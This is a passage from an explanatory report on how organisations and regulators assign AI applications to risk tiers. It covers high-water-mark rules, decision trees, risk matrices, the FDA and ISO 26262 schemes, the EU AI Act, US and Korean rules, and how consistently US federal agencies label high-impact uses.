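The agency combines the ratings in two stages, using a method that FIPS 199 calls the "high water mark", as quoted in a Knox Systems guide for software vendors. First, if a system holds several types of information, the agency takes the highest rating any of them has for each security objective. It then combines the three resulting ratings into one under a companion standard, FIPS 200. KirkpatrickPrice's *Determining Impact to Your Assets* explains that a system is low-impact if all three ratings are low, moderate-impact if at least one is moderate and none is high, and high-impact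 if any is high.

Suppose a hospital's system holds patient records and staff rotas, and the hospital rates them this way:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | High | High | Moderate |
| Staff rotas | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Whole system | High | High | Moderate |

The system is high-impact. Adding more harmless information to it would never lower that result, whereas in an average it would.

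The Australian assessment covered earlier uses the same rule across its eight types of risk, and an assessor could apply it to any set of severity grades. Under this rule, a system with the worst possible effects on people would go in the top tier, whereas in Canada it could go in Level II.

A drawback of letting one major rating put an application in the top tier is that the tier can fill up. Suppose each type of harm has a 10% chance of getting a major rating, independently of the others. With three types, 27% of applications would have at least one major rating. With eight, 57% would. In practice the ratings tend to rise and fall together, so the real share would be lower, but adding a type of harm can only raise an application's tier. An organisation that adds a ninth type to be thorough may make its tiers less useful for deciding what to examine first.

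The method also discards information, because an application with one high rating gets the same tier as one rated high on everything. And because a system takes the rating of its most sensitive part, a team has a reason to split it so that the other parts are rated lower. Separating rotas from patient records, for example, can be good engineering if it stops a failure in one from reaching the other. But if the two still share a login or a database, the split lowers a rating without reducing the risk.

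### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the arithmetic with a short series of questions. Kiritz and colleagues describe one that Mankotia and Joshi proposed for banks in 2013. An assessor first asks whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, the model goes in the low tier and the assessment ends. Otherwise, the assessor asks whether the bank uses the model for critical decisions, or for regulatory or financial reporting. The last question is whether the amount of money involved exceeds a threshold.

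| Measures risk, price or value? | Critical decisions or reporting? | Above the money threshold? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | Not asked | Low |
| Yes | No | No | Low |
| Yes | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High |

Anyone in the bank can follow this method and see why a model got its tier. It also avoids a score that looks more exact than it is. A loan officer who disagrees with the result can point to the answer that caused it, which is much harder with a weighted total of dozens of components.

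However, the opening question can put a model in the low tier before anyone asks how its output is used. The language model from earlier that summarises loan applicants' bank statements only writes text. It doesn't calculate a risk, a price or a value, so an assessor who takes the question literally would put it in the low tier. But if the summary wrongly reports a missed payment, the applicant may be refused a loan. Asking the question about critical decisions first would fix this case, and would probably put more models in the higher tiers.

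Yes-or-no answers also force assessors to treat very different cases alike. An exposure just above the threshold counts the same as one a thousand times larger. Designers can add more branches, but the tree soon becomes hard to draw and follow. Kiritz and colleagues have seen simple materiality questions put too many models in the higher tiers, a problem that taking the highest rating can also cause.

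### Likelihood-by-severity matrices

Unlike these three methods, a risk matrix has to include likelihood. The assessor grades likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, often from 1 to 5, and reads the tier from the cell where they meet. The cells are usually coloured green, yellow or red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes much of the method's appeal to its simplicity and traffic-light colours, and says that people now use matrices without question.

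Likelihood needs a unit, such as failures per use or failures per year, before anyone can grade it. If a hospital's summarising tool invents a diagnosis once in 50,000 summaries, and the hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year, it should expect four invented diagnoses a year. An assessor looking at the rate per summary could reasonably choose the lowest likelihood grade, while another looking at the yearly count could choose a high one.

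Multiplying the two grades causes a different problem. The grades are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. On the UK government's scale, covered earlier, a level 1 loss to the organisation is under £10,000 and a level 5 loss is over £1 million. The larger loss is more than a hundred times the smaller, but its grade is only five times as high. A team that multiplies grades would give the same score of 5 to an almost certain level 1 loss and a very unlikely level 5 loss. Whether those risks are equal depends on what the likelihood grades mean, which can't be determined from the product.

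#### Cox's results

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Organisations were using matrices in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, and national and international standards encouraged their use. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improved decisions, so he examined their mathematics instead.

To illustrate the main problem, suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides both at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both axes is low, a risk above 0.5 on both is high, and any other risk is medium. The expected loss is probability multiplied by severity.

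| Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.240 |
| 0.51 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.051 |

The matrix gives the higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected loss, which is about a fifth of the other's. An organisation that deals with medium risks before low ones would start with the wrong risk.

The problem extends beyond cases near the dividing line. Cox found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, which Talbot (2018) lists among the method's limitations. If risks in the two-by-two example are spread evenly over the square, one-eighth of random pairs combine a low risk with a high one, the only combination that the matrix is certain to rank correctly. Another three-eighths get the same rating, so the matrix doesn't rank them. The remaining half pair a medium risk with a low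 or high one, and the order may be wrong. It is wrong for about 17% of low-medium pairs and about 2% of medium-high pairs.

On these assumptions, the matrix reverses only about 5% of all pairs. Ties are a much bigger limitation than reversals. The results get worse when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms tend to be less likely. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's mathematics, points out that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix.

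For example, suppose that every risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. The risks in the low cell have probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their expected losses are between 0.125 and about 0.141. Every risk in a medium cell has an expected loss below 0.125. The matrix therefore rates all the larger risks as low and all the smaller ones as medium.

Real risks rarely line up this neatly, but severity and frequency are often negatively correlated, including in AI applications. In the earlier example, a retailer's chatbot often misstates a refund policy, while a hospital tool very occasionally adds a false diagnosis. Organisations put a great deal of effort into preventing severe harms, which makes them rarer.

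Cox's test assumes that expected loss is the right measure. An organisation can reasonably treat one death as worse than many small losses with the same total value, and colour its matrix accordingly, provided it does so deliberately and consistently. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review in which the matrices in most of the papers examined did not meet that standard, and some of their red cells were less risky than some of their yellow ones. JPT adds that there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges on each axis, so many practitioners use the ranges in their company's guidance.

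A finer grid reduces ties, but only if assessors can place a risk accurately within it. For a new AI application, they may have no failure data. A ten-by-ten matrix filled in by guesswork looks more convincing than a small one but is no more informative.

### Model influence and decision consequence

Another matrix replaces likelihood with how much the decision depends on the model, which a team can judge before it has any failure data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed this matrix in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Following the document is optional, and Henderson reports in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that it was still a draft in 2026, more than a year after the public comment period closed.

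Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence compared with the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong. Assessors rate the two separately, and model risk rises with either. The FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of the adverse outcome when rating decision consequence.

In one of the draft's two invented examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low risk could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. Together, these two grades make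 the model risk high.

In the other example, a manufacturer uses a model to check images of vials for the wrong volume of an injectable drug. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, set out a similar matrix in full. They adapted it from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The FDA also drew on that standard.

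| Ratings for influence and consequence, in either order | Model risk |
|---|---|
| Both low | Low |
| One low and one medium | Low-medium |
| Both medium, or one low and one high | Medium |
| One medium and one high | Medium-high |
| Both high | High |

Both FDA examples get the same result in this table. Kandikatla and Radeljić use it to rate automated bank loan decisions as high risk (high influence, high consequence), predictions of which students may drop out as medium-high (high influence, medium consequence), and scheduling of patients' appointments as low-medium (medium influence, low consequence).

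Influence separates situations that a severity grade alone would treat alike. A doctor who reads a patient's full record and then a summary depends on the summary far less than a doctor who reads only the summary. If the summary omits an allergy, the error could kill the patient in either case, but the first doctor is less likely to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

The rating is only as accurate as the team's description of how people work. If the manufacturer stops measuring its samples, or takes them from the wrong part of the batch, the model's influence rises even though the model hasn't changed. A person who approves every output without reading it adds no independent evidence, so their approval shouldn't lower the influence rating.

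Consequence can also be graded too low. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate appointment scheduling as low consequence because errors are unlikely to harm patients' health directly. That is probably right for a routine check-up, but a delayed appointment for suspected cancer could do serious harm. A hospital that uses one scheduling tool for both should grade it by the more urgent use.

The table also treats influence and consequence as interchangeable. A café's tool that publishes unchecked slogans has high influence and low consequence, while the vial checker has low influence and high consequence, yet both are rated medium risk. Few people would want to spend the same effort examining both, and a team that starts with impact would have good reason to set a higher minimum tier for severe consequences.

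### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, car engineers combine three grades for each hazard. They rate severity from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). They rate exposure from 1 to 4 by how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. They rate controllability from 1 (almost any driver could prevent the harm) to 3 (many drivers could not). Each scale also has a zero, for hazards that need no special safety classification.

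The standard presents the results in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer.

| Sum of the three grades | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | Level D, the most demanding |
| 9 | Level C |
| 8 | Level B |
| 7 | Level A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

Suppose a fault makes a car steer sharply at motorway speed. The injuries could be fatal (3), cars spend a lot of time at that speed (4), and most drivers couldn't correct the steering in time (3). The sum is 10, so the hazard is in Level D. If engineers limit the force of the steering motor so that almost any driver can hold the wheel straight, the controllability grade falls to 1 and the hazard moves to Level B.

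Adding grades makes more sense here than multiplying grades from an arbitrary scale. When every step represents the same ratio, adding the grades amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. The upper exposure grades cover situations that make up less than 1%, 1% to 10%, and more than 10% of driving time, so each step is roughly a factor of ten. The controllability grades follow a similar pattern in the share of drivers who would fail to avoid harm. Severity has no such scale, so treating one severity step as equal to a tenfold change in exposure is a judgement about how much worse a death is than a serious injury.

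Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the component fails. Engineers can therefore classify a hazard before they know how reliable the component will be, then use the classification to set the reliability it needs. This would also suit AI applications. For example, a hospital can find out how many of its patients have an allergy even if it doesn't know how often its tool omits one.

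The rule handles rare emergencies poorly. A fatal and uncontrollable hazard in a very uncommon situation scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is only Level A. If people use an AI application mainly in a crisis, rarity is a poor reason to give it a lower tier, because the crisis is when they depend on it most. Controllability also assumes that someone can act, as a driver can by gripping the wheel. This assumption fails for a loan applicant who never sees the summary that needs correcting.

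### Organising judgement

These rules involve choices that data can't settle, such as how many points a question deserves or where one tier ends and the next begins. Their defenders accept this. Kiritz and colleagues write that banks' tiering tools "serve primarily to systematize the application of judgment" and don't directly quantify risk. On this view, nobody should treat a model that scores 59 as more dangerous than one that scores 57. The tool is meant to ensure that assessors ask the same questions about every model and that others can see how they reached the answer. Kiritz and colleagues therefore advise banks to emphasise the tier rather than the score.

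Talbot similarly argues that the discussion among people filling in a matrix can be more useful than the resulting rating. Two colleagues who disagree about whether an error is rare may discover that one is counting errors per summary and the other per year.

Banks also need a way to divide their effort among models. Kiritz and colleagues describe a firm that tested every model to the same high standard. Its validation staff fell so far behind that the delays held up the business. To reduce the workload, the firm excluded all its non-statistical models from oversight, and then got into trouble with its supervisors over its money-laundering detection and stress-testing models. Even crude tiers would probably have served the firm better.

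This answers part of Cox's criticism well. A bank with three tiers doesn't need to rank every pair of models correctly, so ties within a tier do little harm. It answers the problem of reversals less well. If the tier determines how thoroughly staff examine a model, a larger risk in a lower tier will get less scrutiny than a smaller risk in a higher tier, whether or not anyone calls the tier a measurement.

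Another difficulty is that developers typically choose weights that seem sensible, run the scorecard on the bank's existing models, and adjust it until the tiers match the old ones or the experts' expectations. The first attempt often puts too many models in the top tier. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a tier too narrow if it holds fewer than about 10% of the models, and a higher tier too broad if it holds more than about 30% to 40%.

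That is sensible if the aim is to share out a limited number of reviewers. It also means that the top tier holds the models that worry the bank most relative to its others, which may not include every model that could do serious harm. A company whose applications all screen job candidates would have to put most of those applications in the lower tiers to meet the same targets.

The developers adjust the tool until it agrees with the experts, so that agreement is not evidence that the experts are right. Kiritz and colleagues report that most firms see general business uses, such as direct mail, budgeting and employee compensation, as having the least potential impact. A mistake in a pay model may well have little effect on a bank's accounts, but staff who are underpaid for a year would rate its impact higher. A scorecard calibrated to the bank's view will keep putting that model in a low tier.

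## Tiers set by lists of uses in law and policy

Organisations that use scorecards or matrices judge the impact of their own applications. In the European Union's AI Act, legislators made much of that judgement in advance by banning some uses of AI and listing others as high-risk, so a company mainly has to check whether its application is among them. A bank whose software scores loan applicants doesn't have to grade the harm of a wrongful refusal, because the Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Companies may still sell and use high-risk systems if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

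### The EU's questions in order

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the software is an AI system and what its provider intends it for. Some automated decisions fall outside the AI Act at this point. A bank's fixed rule refusing anyone who earns less than a set amount probably isn't AI, because it infers nothing, even though it may turn away the same people as a trained model.

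In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, the legal scholar Gil Gasiola sets out the remaining steps as a series of yes-or-no questions. The table gives a shortened version.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act prohibit this use, with no exception that applies? | Banned | Next question |
| Is it a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, that needs an outside safety assessment? | High-risk | Next question |
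| Does its intended purpose appear in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses? | Next question | No duties tied to a risk tier |
| Does it pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights? | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |

The order matters because the exemption in the last row applies only to uses listed in Annex III. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk because it is a safety component.

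### Prohibited uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Some of the bans have exceptions, such as one that lets employers use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Gil Gasiola points out that the Act doesn't state which tier an excepted system belongs to. He argues that it should be high-risk, since the danger remains and lawmakers only decided that the benefits outweigh it. Otherwise, the system could in theory drop to the bottom tier. The gap looks small in practice, because the bans he identifies as having this kind of exception concern emotion recognition, remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and crime prediction, and all four subjects also appear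 in Annex III.

The ninth prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added it to the Act in July. A provider breaks the law by selling a system meant for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material without major technical changes. An image generator sold for advertising could therefore be illegal because of its capabilities and weak safeguards. For deployers, the prohibition depends only on the purpose of the use.

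### AI in regulated products

The product-safety route covers AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate. A system is high-risk if it is either such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, this applies whether or not the provider sells the AI separately from the product.

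The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that chooses where an empty lift should wait only shortens queues, so it isn't one unless a fault in it could send the lift off with its doors open. In that case, it would be a safety component however the manufacturer describes it.

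The amendment also removed machinery, such as industrial robots, from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add equivalent rules to the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

Annex III covers emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, but not the summarising of patient records. The hospital's summarising tool is therefore high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If it doesn't, its provider has no high-risk duties under the Act, even though a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient.

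### Listed uses and the credit-screening tool

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page reproduces the list, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. An application has to match a specific use within an area. Under essential services, for instance, the list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

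Credit screening falls under point 5(b), which covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons". Natural persons are individuals, so the entry doesn't cover tools that assess only companies. It also excludes fraud detection, although a customer wrongly flagged for fraud may have as much trouble as one with a bad credit score.

If the bank's software gives each applicant a score, it is clearly high-risk. The earlier example is harder to classify because the software only summarises bank statements for a loan officer. Its provider might argue that summarising isn't evaluating, or claim an exemption.

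Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The bank's summary could count as preparation, but if the officer refuses a loan because the software added a missed payment that never happened, the software has influenced the decision.

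The exemption is also never available to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate matters such as someone's economic situation. Producing a summary that highlights signs of financial trouble would very likely count as profiling. Software that only copies transactions into a standard table would have a better claim to the exemption.

The Commission's original proposal had no such exemption. Gil Gasiola explains that the Parliament and the Council wanted classification to depend on a system's context as well as its place on the list. As a result, providers again judge their own risk, and they save money if they find it low. As a check, they must write down their assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration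 duty but reduced the information providers must supply.

### Customer service and transparency duties

The retailer's chatbot is not a prohibited use. It is also not high-risk, because it isn't a safety component and Annex III doesn't list customer service in shops.

Under Article 50, its provider must still make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026 and that the Commission published guidelines on them in July. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

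These duties would do little to help a shopper in the same position as Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada passenger. The shopper would know that the answer came from software, but not that it misstated the refund policy.

### What the provider presents the system as

The tier depends on intended purpose, so a provider has a reason to describe its product in a way that avoids the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission would interpret such descriptions, including those in contracts, terms of service and usage policies.

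Suppose the software company in the earlier example sells the same tool to the café, the retailer, the hospital and the bank, and advertises it as an assistant for any document in any business. If the company's materials don't consistently limit the tool's use or rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose and classify the tool as high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

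Adding "not for credit decisions" to the terms of service would not help if the company's website shows a loan officer using the tool to assess an applicant. The company has to state the limits on the tool's use clearly and concretely, and keep to them in all its materials.

This approach closes an obvious loophole, but taken literally it could make nearly every general-purpose assistant high-risk, even one that a café buys only to write menu descriptions. Many providers will probably respond by excluding the Annex III uses in all their materials, which would shift responsibility to any customer that ignores the exclusion. Under Article 25, a bank that repurposes a general assistant for credit scoring becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

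The original provider normally has to help the bank by sharing technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But under the European Parliament and Council amendment, it is free of this obligation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then be legally responsible for software that it has little ability to examine. (The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which don't depend on this classification.)

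The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The European Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026, according to Bollard, King and colleagues' *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). In September, they were still a draft on the Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the consultation had closed on 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

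### When the high-risk rules apply

The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that help providers comply were not ready, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The European Parliament's research service reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

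Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A provider that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type of system. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the requirements for years, while an identical product launched in January 2028 would have to meet them. A wrongful refusal hurts an applicant just as much with either product, so the absence of legal duties doesn't mean that a bank's tool has little impact.

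### The trouble with the pyramid

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Many academic papers have adopted the pyramid, but Gil Gasiola argues that it oversimplifies and distorts the law.

His main objection concerns the "limited risk" level, which is supposed to contain systems with transparency duties. Those duties apply to any system that meets their conditions, including a high-risk one. If the bank's credit-screening tool interviews applicants by chat, its provider has to meet the high-risk requirements and also make sure applicants know they are talking to AI. Someone who thinks each system belongs to only one of the pyramid's four levels could easily overlook the duty to disclose.

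The pyramid also has no level for systems exempted under Article 6(3). They aren't high-risk, but their providers have documentation and registration duties that don't apply to minimal-risk systems. Gil Gasiola therefore adds a "non-high-risk" level between the two.

Even the bottom level has some rules. All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Parliament labels this level "not regulated" in its version of the pyramid. The 2026 amendment lightened this duty but did not abolish it.

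The pyramid does little harm in a short introduction to the Act, but a company that uses it to classify an application can miss some of its legal duties. Gil Gasiola's questions are better suited to classification, though he acknowledges that they don't settle what counts as a significant risk.

### The US federal test

US federal agencies start with the decision that the AI informs when they classify its use. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

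The memo also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients. An agency can rebut this presumption by determining and documenting that a particular use doesn't meet the definition. For example, it might show that doctors make each diagnosis from the original scans and use the AI only to format their reports.

"Principal basis" resembles the FDA's idea of model influence, covered earlier. It seems to require more influence than EU rules do. A listed system in the EU generally stays high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when other evidence matters more. A US agency could argue that an output with the same influence is not a principal basis because it is only a minor factor.

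OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lists 20 common uses that agencies can report collectively, including summarising a lengthy report. But if an official decides a disability claim mainly from an AI summary of the claimant's medical file, that use would meet the definition of high-impact, and the agency would have to report it individually. Once such a use is fully deployed, the agency also reports whether it has tested the AI, assessed its impact, built in a fail-safe and given people a way to appeal.

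Agencies can also waive one or more of the safeguards required for a high-impact use. Unlike a successful rebuttal, a waiver leaves the use in the high-impact category. The agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons. For uses they withhold from the public, they publish only the number of waivers.

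The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't classify a private bank's credit-screening tool or a shop's chatbot.

### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private businesses as well. It defines AI as "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. The listed areas include healthcare, energy and drinking water, as well as assessments with a major effect on an individual's rights and obligations. The law gives hiring and loan screening as examples of such assessments.

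The bank's credit-screening tool would therefore very probably be high-impact, while the retailer's refund chatbot doesn't fit any of these areas. A business has to check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm. In the EU, a provider can consult a Commission service desk or national authorities, but remains responsible for its own classification.

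### Predictability and its price

A tier set by a list depends less on who does the assessment. Two banks with similar credit-scoring software get the same tier in the EU, and neither can lower it by earning points for safeguards, as a Canadian government department can. Lists have no quotas, so a company whose applications all screen job candidates has to treat them all as high-risk. A hiring tool can't get a low rating in the EU just because its mistakes cost the employer little.

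However, a list can put an application in too high or too low a tier. Annex III includes placing targeted job advertisements, so a tool a café uses to target an advert for a weekend waiter is high-risk. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because targeting usually involves profiling people. A supermarket's chatbot that answers questions about ingredients isn't high-risk, although a shopper with an allergy could die if it wrongly says a sauce contains no peanuts.

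Gil Gasiola calls the Act's treatment of dangerous unlisted uses a significant loophole. The Act gives providers a procedure for moving a listed system down a tier if they consider it harmless, but no clear procedure exists for moving an unlisted system up if it is dangerous in a particular setting.

Lawmakers can correct the list, though some corrections are easier than others. The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new act of the Parliament and the Council. But an added use has to belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Car insurance could plausibly join the other types of insurance under essential services. Advice about food allergies doesn't fit any area well, so adding it might require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. New prohibitions always require such an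 amendment. "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, were widely used before the two institutions banned them.

One argument for a short list is that other laws still apply to the uses it leaves out. The supermarket has duties under food and consumer law whether or not a chatbot gives the advice. But those laws don't require the chatbot's provider to follow the AI Act's risk-management process, which the provider of the café's job-advert tool will have to follow.

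## Whether a tier means the same in different organisations

A US government department and a London insurer may mean different things when they each put an AI application in their top tier. The tier an application gets may depend on who assesses it, how the organisation applies its rules, and which rules it follows. A hospital deciding which of its own tools to examine first mostly needs its assessors to agree. A regulator comparing two hospitals also needs them to apply the rules alike, and a company that sells one product in several countries has to deal with different sets of rules.

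### Two assessors, one application

Two careful people can rate the same application's impact differently without either making a mistake. In the earlier hiring example, the impact was minor if the assessor counted one applicant's loss and catastrophic if the assessor counted every applicant's.

Assessors also have biases. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how optimism leads teams to underestimate failures, and how the first estimate people hear pulls their later ones towards it. Two assessors who have both read the vendor's rating may agree for that reason alone, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

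To reduce this subjectivity, Murphy and Matthews break likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that a team can document. The team estimates the likelihood of a discriminatory error by checking whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected people are and how often such errors have happened before. It estimates the impact by looking at how many people an error would reach and how hard it would be to put right. This should help when assessors disagree because each has overlooked something. It will help less when they know the same facts but disagree about how serious those facts are, and a few of the factors, such as "output criticality", still require that kind of judgement.

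Agreement is hard to measure because most applications are in the lower tiers, so assessors can often agree by chance. If two assessors each pick 12% of applications at random and call them high-impact, they will agree on about 79% of all applications (0.12² + 0.88²), nearly all of them ones that both left in the lower tier. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

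US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year and mark the riskier ones, which provides some evidence on consistency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies had marked about 207 of them as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025 they put 175 of these in the new high-impact category, left out 32 and added eight others. If the total is taken as 1,000, the two years' labels agree for 96% of uses, against 69% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.87.

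That is a high figure, but it measures an agency's consistency with itself. Officials could look up the previous year's answer, and some may have copied it. The definition also changed between the two years, so some of the 40 changes probably reflect the new definition rather than a new opinion of the application. A proper test would give the same written descriptions to several assessors who couldn't see one another's answers. Companies have enough material to run such a test. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues describe 107 assessments they conducted with staff at a single large online company, and say that the lack of standardisation across the industry makes such assessments less useful.

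### Two agencies, one rule

In the 2025 inventory, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. They initially presumed that another 110 were high-impact, then decided they weren't. A search of the data for "high-impact" returns both groups, 555 in total. The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

All the agencies apply the same "principal basis" test, described earlier. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* gives counts by agency, rebuilt from the government's file. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

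| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 58.6% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36.3% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27.3% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23.1% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 8.5% |
| Treasury | 129 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

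Veterans Affairs has about a tenth of the uses and nearly half of the high-impact ones. Without it, the government-wide share would be 7.1%.

Different missions explain some of this. NASA told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that most of its AI is still in research, partly because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The agency first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and decided they did not meet the criteria. A program that sorts images of distant galaxies can fail badly without affecting anyone's rights or safety, so a very low rate of high-impact uses at NASA is believable.

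Missions also seem to explain most of the gap between Justice and Homeland Security. According to Brookings, 170 of Justice's uses support law enforcement, as do 86 of Homeland Security's. That works out to 0.67 high-impact uses per law-enforcement use at Justice and 0.64 at Homeland Security. Not every high-impact use concerns law enforcement, but the similar ratios suggest that Justice's higher rate comes largely from doing more police work.

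The same reasoning doesn't explain the gap between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services (HHS). Brookings counts 166 health and medical uses at Veterans Affairs and 89 at HHS. Even if all 201 of Veterans Affairs' other uses were high-impact, at least 14 of its medical uses, or 8%, would also have to be high-impact. At HHS, at most two of the medical uses, or 2%, can be. These assumptions make the gap as small as possible, and the real gap is probably much wider.

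Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of HHS funds research, regulates medicines and pays for care, so "medical" AI at Veterans Affairs may be closer to patients than "medical" AI at HHS. But Veterans Affairs also seems to apply the high-impact label more readily. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports that the department's high-impact uses include a voice bot for call centres and a cybersecurity tool that detects unusual network behaviour and responds automatically. Another agency could easily have treated either as ordinary office technology. A call-centre bot can matter a great deal to a veteran whose payments have stopped, so Veterans Affairs may well be right. If so, some of the other agencies have probably set their threshold too high.

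Readers can't tell from the table which department has judged correctly. They would need to know the details of each use, and many entries are too brief to give them. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided wasn't AI.

### How fast the federal total grew

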